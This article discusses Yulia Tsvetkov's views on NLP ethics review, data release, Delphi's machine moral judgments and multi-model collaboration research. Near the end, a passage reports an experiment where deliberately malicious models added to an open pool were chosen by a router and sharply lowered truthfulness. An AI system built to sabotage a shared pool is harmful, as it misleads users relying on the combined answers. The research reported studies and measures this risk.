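Separate ethics review can also weaken scientific review. Potts described reviewers who notice that a paper rests on a false assumption about gender but call the paper scientifically sound and leave the assumption to the ethics reviewers. He thought they should reject the paper on scientific grounds. Tsvetkov replied that the field didn't even know how to separate the two kinds of review.

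She was also wary of checklists, because they let authors treat the ethics section as paperwork. She wanted authors to think about the specific people who might use their work in unintended ways. Potts had read many bland statements that computing harms the environment and classifiers make errors. He asked his students to name risks that a well-intentioned user might overlook, a request that is harder to answer with a stock sentence.

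When Potts asked whether to abolish ethics review, Tsvetkov said "No!" She thought it had improved a lot in two or three years, although her committee's three chairs couldn't agree on checklists or on how much ethics varies between cultures.

As a remedy, Tsvetkov has students in her ethics course review, for homework, papers that reviewers had flagged but the machine learning conference NeurIPS still accepted. She hides each paper's section on ethics and asks the students to work out what it should cover. They can then read the official ethics reviews and the authors' replies. Students still found problems that the authors hadn't addressed. Tsvetkov includes her own papers with her name removed, and admitted that the feedback isn't easy to hear. She estimated that each class produces 30 or 40 new ethics reviewers.

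Two weaknesses of the assignment came up in the interview. All the papers have already been flagged for ethics review, so students don't practise deciding whether a paper needs it, and she thought technical reviewers went wrong at that step. Potts suggested adding unflagged papers, which she called a good point. The course also attracts only students who are already interested in ethics. Her general NLP course reaches the others, but it covers ethics only in a few lectures at the end, and she wasn't sure this was the right arrangement.

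She didn't expect perfection from authors or reviewers. She said papers criticising how the field handles bias are possible only because somebody took the first steps and got some things wrong.

### Which data should researchers release?

Tsvetkov wants all her research to be open but makes exceptions. For the child welfare project, her team released no data and printed no examples from the caseworkers' notes. In ambiguous cases, her team tries to follow a platform's terms of service. But for a project on propaganda about Russia's war in Ukraine, she said the team might "a little bit, violate terms of service" by releasing text scraped from Russian government outlets, so that others could study how to detect propaganda.

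She defended this by saying that company lawyers write the terms to protect the company's interests, which may differ from what is right. Users also may not know what they have agreed to. She agreed with Potts that ethics reviewers should therefore treat breaches of such terms separately from ethical faults.

Her choices make sense if what matters most is who could be harmed by the release. A family in a child protection file never chose to publish anything and could suffer badly if identified, whereas a state news outlet publishes in order to be read. But she gave no rule for cases in between, such as posts by ordinary people on a public forum. Withholding the original child welfare notes also prevents outside researchers from checking the findings against them.

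### Why she opposed review boards for LLMs

Potts asked whether institutional review boards, which protect people who take part in university research, should oversee the creation of LLMs. Tsvetkov saw no reason for it. The boards would restrict university researchers, who couldn't afford to train the largest models anyway, while the companies that could didn't need a board's approval. She also doubted that a board was the right body for problems as varied as privacy, bias, environmental impact and unequal access.

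Potts then proposed a board just for LLMs. Her first objection is weaker here, since a new body could have authority over companies too. She still opposed it because she didn't want policies that would "restrict research". When he said people had told him LLMs were the most dangerous thing in the field, she answered, "I don't think so. I don't know." She added that she wasn't closely connected to that research. She thought very large models mainly helped big companies make money and win publicity, and contributed little to science while their makers kept them closed.

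This was before ChatGPT, when the biggest model Potts could name was Google's PaLM. By her autumn 2024 lectures, misuse had become a larger part of the risks she described. The case for some authority over companies is stronger than it was in 2022 because far more people now use their models, though someone who takes misuse seriously could still think a university board is the wrong remedy.

### Interpretability and external control

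She wanted technical research instead. Her first priority was interpretability, which means finding out why a model produces a particular output. Developers can test a model for known problems, but they can't test every situation people will use it in. She thought a proper explanation would have to trace an output back to the training data as well as the model's parameters. Outsiders usually can't obtain the data, and there is too much of it to search easily.

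Her other priority was control over models, which wrote fluently but couldn't reliably keep to the facts and reflected the values of whoever had written most of their training text. She wanted "some external control component", independent of the model, so that developers could correct a newly discovered problem without retraining everything. Her group's later modular systems build on a similar idea.

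A later experiment shows how a component like this can work. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-2, an old model, to propose several continuations of a story. Delphi, a system trained to predict people's moral judgments, then picked the most morally positive one. Human raters scored these stories 12.1% to 30.5% higher than the strongest alternatives on qualities such as care and fairness, and the writing was no worse. Tsvetkov is the fourteenth of the paper's 18 authors.

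Potts had hoped that external modules could provide "hard guarantees" about what a model will do. Choosing between candidates can't provide such guarantees, because every candidate might be bad. The system that chooses can also be biased, and Delphi already had a reputation for that.

### The dispute over Delphi

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi, which gives a short verdict on a situation that a user types in. The team behind it, led by Yejin Choi, put a public demonstration online. The verdict for "killing a bear" is "it's wrong", but for killing a bear to save a child it changes to "it's okay", and for killing one to please a child it is "it's wrong". Some of Delphi's other answers were offensive or absurd, and people on Twitter fiercely attacked the project.

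Tsvetkov, who wasn't one of Delphi's ten original authors, defended the project in the Stanford interview. She argued that language models make moral decisions whether or not anyone intends them to, and that Delphi's creators were among the first to say so openly. She said the project was imperfect but the reaction was "out of proportion". Potts added that the public demonstration had let outsiders find Delphi's faults, and that punishing the team for this would teach others to be less open.

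This answers the personal attacks better than it answers the more careful critics. Talat, Blix and colleagues published their objections in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), six months before the interview, and expanded them in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), two months after it.

Talat and colleagues object first to averaging people's moral judgments. The average of a crowd's guesses at an ox's weight can be very close because the ox has a true weight. Moral questions have no such measurable answer, and the majority may be prejudiced, as it is against Roma people in parts of Europe. Delphi's creators said the system only describes what people think, but the critics reply that a verdict such as "you shouldn't" is an instruction, whatever the intention behind it.

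They also argue that moral views improve through debate, and that nobody can debate with Delphi or hold it responsible. The crowdworkers who supplied the judgments have no control over how Delphi combines them. Greater accuracy wouldn't solve this, so the critics call such systems "unsafe at any accuracy". They prefer safety measures that, like seat belts, protect people without any understanding of ethics.

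Some of their objections closely resemble Tsvetkov's complaints about hate speech research. Delphi learned from short descriptions with little context, and most of the source data's annotators whose demographics were recorded were white Americans. She may have thought the question worth asking even with a crude method, which would fit her willingness to accept imperfect first attempts.

In the 2025 paper, Jiang, Tsvetkov and their colleagues acknowledge that Delphi is biased, has limited knowledge of other cultures and isn't ready to guide people's everyday decisions. They tested it on 8,094 statements that a particular group has a particular right, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them overall, but about 6% of those concerning groups defined by wealth or class, including poor and homeless people. When the team changed the wording to say that people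 *should have* the right, the overall figure fell to 0.2%. Further training on corrected answers to questions from the public demonstration reduced the 1.3% to 0.7% and the 0.2% to 0.1%.

They also built a hybrid version that can override crowdsourced moral judgments. It splits a situation into parts and collects Delphi's judgments on each part and on several paraphrases. It then adds judgments from rules such as "do not kill", drops those that conflict with the rest, and takes a majority vote. For "mass genocide for greater good", Delphi judged "achieve a greater good" positively, but the hybrid's final judgment was negative. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate on difficult questions from the public and 2.0% less accurate on ordinary ones.

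The paper reports that Delphi matched crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. The comparison favours Delphi because it had trained on 1.7 million judgments from the same collection. The result shows that Delphi had learned the crowdworkers' opinions well, but it is little evidence of whether those opinions were right.

The hybrid partly addresses the objection to averaging, because a rule can override a common prejudice and people can trace which rule or verdict led to the result. It doesn't address the objection about accountability, because somebody still has to choose the rules and a person affected by a verdict has no way to appeal. Using Delphi to select stories also supports the critics' claim about description and prescription, since its predictions of what people approve of then determine what readers see.

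But the critics' alternative also requires moral judgment. Engineers can design a seat belt without a theory of ethics because people broadly agree on what counts as an injury in a crash. There is no such agreement about hate speech, so the designers of a filter must decide what counts as harm and to whom. This supports Tsvetkov's point that models make moral decisions anyway. It is a good reason for researchers to study those decisions and expose them to criticism, but a much weaker reason to build a system to make moral judgments of its own.

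## Why does she favour many collaborating models over a single one?

Tsvetkov argues that no language model can be free from bias, so she and her colleagues would rather get several models built by different people to work together than make a single model as balanced as possible. Shangbin Feng, a doctoral researcher at the University of Washington, led the three main papers on this idea, and Tsvetkov is the last author of each.

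### What one model leaves out

*When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes the general argument that a monolithic model, meaning one general-purpose model from one organisation, underrepresents data, skills and people. The team first posted this position paper in February 2025.

A model's training data is a snapshot of text that misses later changes in the world and often lacks private or copyrighted text that would help particular users. The biggest languages and dialects dominate the data, and people rarely write down some of their social norms.

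The team points out that no model was best at every skill. In November 2024, Gemini led one leaderboard, GPT-4o another, and a version of InternLM a third.

The team says that models lean towards Western culture and the majority opinion in their training text. Relying on one model also means relying on one group of developers, who mostly work for big technology companies and often have advanced degrees. Most users have no say in those developers' decisions.

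Feng and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on further training of a single model. They say that retraining a huge model is expensive, and that private text shouldn't go into it at all. Training that fixes one skill can damage others, and companies have little incentive to serve groups who won't bring in profit.

The argument from skills is the weakest of these. The published paper still cites the same 2024 leaderboards as the February 2025 version. Even if different models still lead different tests, a user could switch between them without making them collaborate. Feng and colleagues also concede that a future method might close the gaps in a single model. The argument about developers is more durable, because one company would still make the decisions about even a flawless model.

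### Four levels of collaboration

The position paper sorts the existing methods of multi-LLM collaboration by what the models share.

| Level | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| API | A program chooses which model answers | Easy questions go to a small, cheap model |
| Text | Models read and respond to each other's writing | Several models debate an answer |
| Logit | The system combines the models' scores for each possible next token | It subtracts the scores of a model trained to be toxic |
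| Weight | The system merges the numbers inside the models | It averages several models into one |

Text-level methods usually need the most computation to run because several models have to generate text. Weight-level methods need the least because they usually produce one model. The logit-level example resembles the external control that Tsvetkov asked for in 2022. Feng and colleagues admit that industry has made little use of most of these methods.

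### One question answered in three ways

Pluralistic alignment means making AI systems reflect the differing values of many people instead of one averaged preference. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) aims to do this by connecting a large base model to several smaller community models, each trained on text from one culture, group or point of view.

The team made six community models by further training copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on the same left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and Reddit text as in the 2023 study of political bias. The base model needs no retraining, so the method can work with a commercial model whose inner workings are secret.

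The invented question "Should our city ban cars from its centre?" shows how the system's three aims differ. For each aim, the community models first write comments on the question.

**Overton pluralism** means showing the range of reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable at a given time. The base model summarises all six comments in one answer, which might cover clean air, disabled access and lost trade.

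**Steerable pluralism** means adopting a view that the user requests. If the user asks for a conservative answer, the base model picks the comment that best reflects conservatism and uses it to write the answer.

**Distributional pluralism** means matching a population's spread of views. The base model reads one comment at a time and gives a probability for each possible answer. The system then averages these probabilities, weighting each community by its share of the population:

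*d* = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*d*ₖ

Here *d*ᵢ is the base model's set of probabilities given community *i*'s comment, and the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1. Suppose there are three communities, and the probability of "yes" is 80% given the left-leaning comment, 55% given the centrist one and 20% given the right-leaning one. In a city where these groups make up 30%, 40% and 30% of residents, the combined probability of "yes" is 24 + 22 + 6 = 52%. If the shares were 50%, 30% and 20%, it would be 60.5%. This mode only works if the base model's provider reveals the model's probabilities.

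### How well it worked

The team tested the system with six base models. For the Overton aim, they used a set of situations, each with a list of relevant values, and software checked how many of those values each answer reflected. Coverage rose by 68.5% on average, but this is a relative gain from a low start. With ChatGPT as the base model, answers covered 29% of the listed values, and 38% after the team added community models for the cultures of different continents.

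The community models improved ChatGPT's accuracy more on one steering task than on the other. In one task, ChatGPT had to decide whether a given value supported a situation, opposed it or could do either. Its accuracy, averaged over the three possible answers, was 68.7% with the community models and 55.5% with a prompt that asked for diverse views. In the other, it had to predict the most common survey answer in an American demographic group, and its accuracy rose only from 53.1% to 56.4%.

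To test the distributional aim, the team measured the distance between the model's probabilities and real survey answers from different countries, where zero means a perfect match. ChatGPT's average distance fell from 0.435 to 0.316. Across the models tested, the improvement was largest for the United States (25.8%) and smallest for Nigeria (9.3%), which is unsurprising because the community models had learned from mostly American text. Adding a model of Asian culture reduced the distance for Asian countries by a further 5.2%, and adding one of African culture reduced it for African countries by a further 6.7%.

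The base model also keeps a lot of control over the final answer. On average, only 51.2% of the community models' comments were reflected in the answer, and about a third of the answer's sentences contained material that was in none of the comments. A community's view can therefore be missing from the answer even when the community has a model in the pool.

### Who may speak for a community?

Models trained on Reddit or left-leaning news learn from Reddit users or journalists, and neither group is a fair sample of left-leaning Americans. The cultural models are even cruder, with a single model for all of Africa.

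*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) criticises a method that, like Modular Pluralism, weights community models by population shares. It calls the idea that each model represents its population a "strong and difficult-to-test assumption", and instead uses survey data on people's values. This avoids the assumption, but surveys directly cover only questions that someone has asked.

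Accuracy wouldn't be enough anyway, because a model could predict a group's opinions perfectly even if nobody in the group had agreed to it or could correct it. Talat and colleagues made a similar criticism of Delphi.

Communities could build their own models, but Feng and colleagues acknowledge in the position paper that not everyone knows how to train one, least of all people who are already underrepresented. They suggest software that would take a few sentences of feedback from a user, then gather data, train a model and contribute it on the user's behalf. This would let more people take part, but the software's developer would heavily influence which text represented the user's community.

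*Modular Pluralism* warns that hateful groups might seek representation too, and advises operators to make sure that no community model is "specially engineered for malicious purposes". This would exclude a model built for sabotage but not one from a community that sincerely holds hateful views, so operators would still have to decide whether to admit it.

### Combining 32 contributed models

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, tried collaboration among models that other people had built. They approached 236 researchers and received 61 models, nearly all small. They kept the 32 that did best on sample questions, combined up to all 32 at a time using 14 existing methods, and tested the combinations on 15 tasks in five areas.

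The best systems beat the strongest baselines by 15.42% on average, with a 95% interval of 10.09% to 21.13%. The baselines included Llama 3.1 405B, which has more than twice as many parameters as the 32 models combined. The gains varied widely by area.

| Area | Best combined system | Strongest baseline | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 81.3 | 78.5 | 3.5% |
| Reasoning | 79.7 | 75.7 | 5.2% |
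| Knowledge | 37.0 | 34.8 | 6.3% |
| Safety | 69.0 | 56.6 | 21.9% |
| Following instructions | 12.22 | 8.36 | 46.2% |

These five gains average 16.6%, slightly above the headline figure. The last one is hard to interpret because it comes from a reward model, a program that scores the quality of answers on a scale with no natural zero. Adding 10 points to every score would cut the gain from 46% to 21% without changing the answers. Without the last gain, the average is 9.2%. Feng and colleagues also checked the instruction-following results with four other automated judges, and the combined system won or tied in nearly every comparison. It is probably better at following instructions, but we can't tell from the percentage how much better.

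Another possible objection is that the best methods adjust the models using sample questions from each task, while the baselines were used unmodified. The team therefore trained Llama 3.1 405B on data from the tasks. It improved in four of the five areas but remained behind the best combined system in all five.

The baselines' age matters more. The team chose open models from about 2024 because most of the contributed models date from then. They added four newer open models in an appendix, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6. The combined systems beat all four on five of the 15 tasks, mainly ones involving factual recall, safety or open-ended requests, but the newer models led in mathematics and other reasoning. The comparison left out the leading closed models, so it can't show that a pool of small models rivals the best systems of late 2026.

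### Which methods worked, and what they cost

Choosing one model for each question worked badly in large pools, because a larger pool makes the right model harder to find. The team also tried a cascade, which passes a question from model to model until one gives an answer with high enough confidence. The cascade's accuracy in mathematics fell from 53.7% with two models to 38.2% with 32.

The three best methods all changed the models' weights. The top one, model swarms, repeatedly shifts the weights towards those that have done best on sample questions. It requires models with the same architecture, and the contributed models had different ones, so the team trained 32 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, each to imitate one contributor's model, and combined the copies.

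The result is a single small model that uses about one seventy-sixth of the computation Llama 3.1 405B needs to answer a question. By contrast, a method in which 32 models revise their answers after reading each other's takes 65 model calls per question. The most successful alternative to a single model is therefore also a single model when people use it, but one that originates in many people's work. That origin seems to help, since training one copy on all 32 models' answers at once gave worse results than merging separate copies.

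To separate the effect of diversity from that of extra computing, the team compared pools of eight models each. Performance rose by 13.8% on average from the least to the most diverse pools. Mixing models from different countries raised it by 18.8%. Choosing pools by how differently the models answered raised it by only 3.8%, though those pools didn't differ much from one another to begin with.

### Did it represent cultures and values better?

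Feng and colleagues say the combined systems are especially good at representing diverse people, citing an average gain of 21.58% over the large baselines on two tests. On the first, about everyday customs around the world, the best combined system scored 68.6% and the best baseline 64.8%. On the second, which asks whether particular values support or oppose an action, the scores were 77.3% and 56.3%. Most of the gain comes from the second test, which uses a list of values generated by a language model.

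Contributors had trained their models for purposes such as checking claims about novels, using software tools and solving mathematical problems, so these also weren't community models in the earlier sense. Only one of the 32 descriptions mentions a culture, and that model was trained for awareness of Chinese culture. The higher scores may therefore come more from better general judgment than from any community's own knowledge. A fairer test would use models that communities had built to express their own views, and have members of those communities judge the answers.

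### Do different models give different answers?

Using many models together adds little if they all give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found evidence in *Artificial Hivemind* that they often do. Tsvetkov is the seventh of the paper's ten authors, so this objection to her approach comes partly from her own work.

The team gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. Software then scored how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models "may not yield true diversity" when their training was similar.

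Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores lack a proper comparison. Answers to unrelated requests score about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same request will have a lot in common. Even answers that expressed different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. The original study's pairs still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as these answers did, so some excess similarity remained.

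Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 80.5% of their own models' time metaphors compared time to a river, a comparison people have made since antiquity. Models clearly favour certain ideas, but we don't know whether they do so more than people do, because neither team measured how much human answers vary.

Jiang and colleagues haven't published a formal reply, but they have softened their paper's wording. Schaeffer and colleagues quote an earlier version that called for solutions "at the model training level". Jiang and colleagues now describe training as one part of a broader solution and say that the comparison with unrelated answers isn't "a matched baseline".

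*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* addresses the worry that different models give similar answers by comparing eight of its own. On Jiang and colleagues' requests, two different models gave matching answers 42.4% of the time, while one model matched its own earlier answers 56.7% of the time. Two other datasets showed the same pattern. The contributed models are not interchangeable, but this test is easy to pass, because a model that repeats itself a lot makes any other model look different. The test also doesn't show whether the differences correspond to the views of real groups of people.

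### What happens when anyone can contribute?

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) identifies trade-offs involving safety and inclusivity when developers train a model on plural values. Open pools of models are also a safety risk because they can include malicious models. Feng and colleagues replaced two of the eight models in a pool with deliberately malicious ones. When a program chose which model should answer, it picked a malicious one for 82% to 93% of questions, and accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell from about 65% to 19%. Two methods that combined several models' answers showed no comparable damage.

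A contributor can dominate without being malicious. In another test, the team added a model with a consistent stance on contested questions. With one copy among eight models, the choosing program's answers moved all the way to that model's position. The answers from model swarms moved 60% of the way with one copy and 80% with two. A system meant to represent many groups would need rules about how much influence each contributor may have.

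### An alternative to AI built by a few firms

Feng and colleagues make the political claim that AI's power is "concentrated in the hands of a few private firms" that develop their models in secret. They argue that systems which affect everyone should be open to scrutiny and wider participation. If many people supply the models that make up a system, they have a legitimate claim to influence how others use it. They could withdraw a model or allow only certain uses, and the operator could rebuild the system without that model. The team also suggests paying contributors according to how much their models help.

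In the paper, the team acknowledges that none of this exists yet. The systems were "assembled and operated centrally, by us", and all the contributors were academics who took part by agreeing to the use of a model they had already released. The team hopes to include people outside universities and speakers of underserved languages later.

The experiment also relies more on large firms than the political claim might suggest. Of the 61 contributed models, 47 build on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 or Meta's Llama 3.1, and the copies used for merging were all Qwen models. Researchers adapted these models for their own purposes, but Alibaba and Meta had already chosen most of the pretraining data. Contributors can withdraw their own models from the pool, but they depend on such companies to keep releasing new models to build on.
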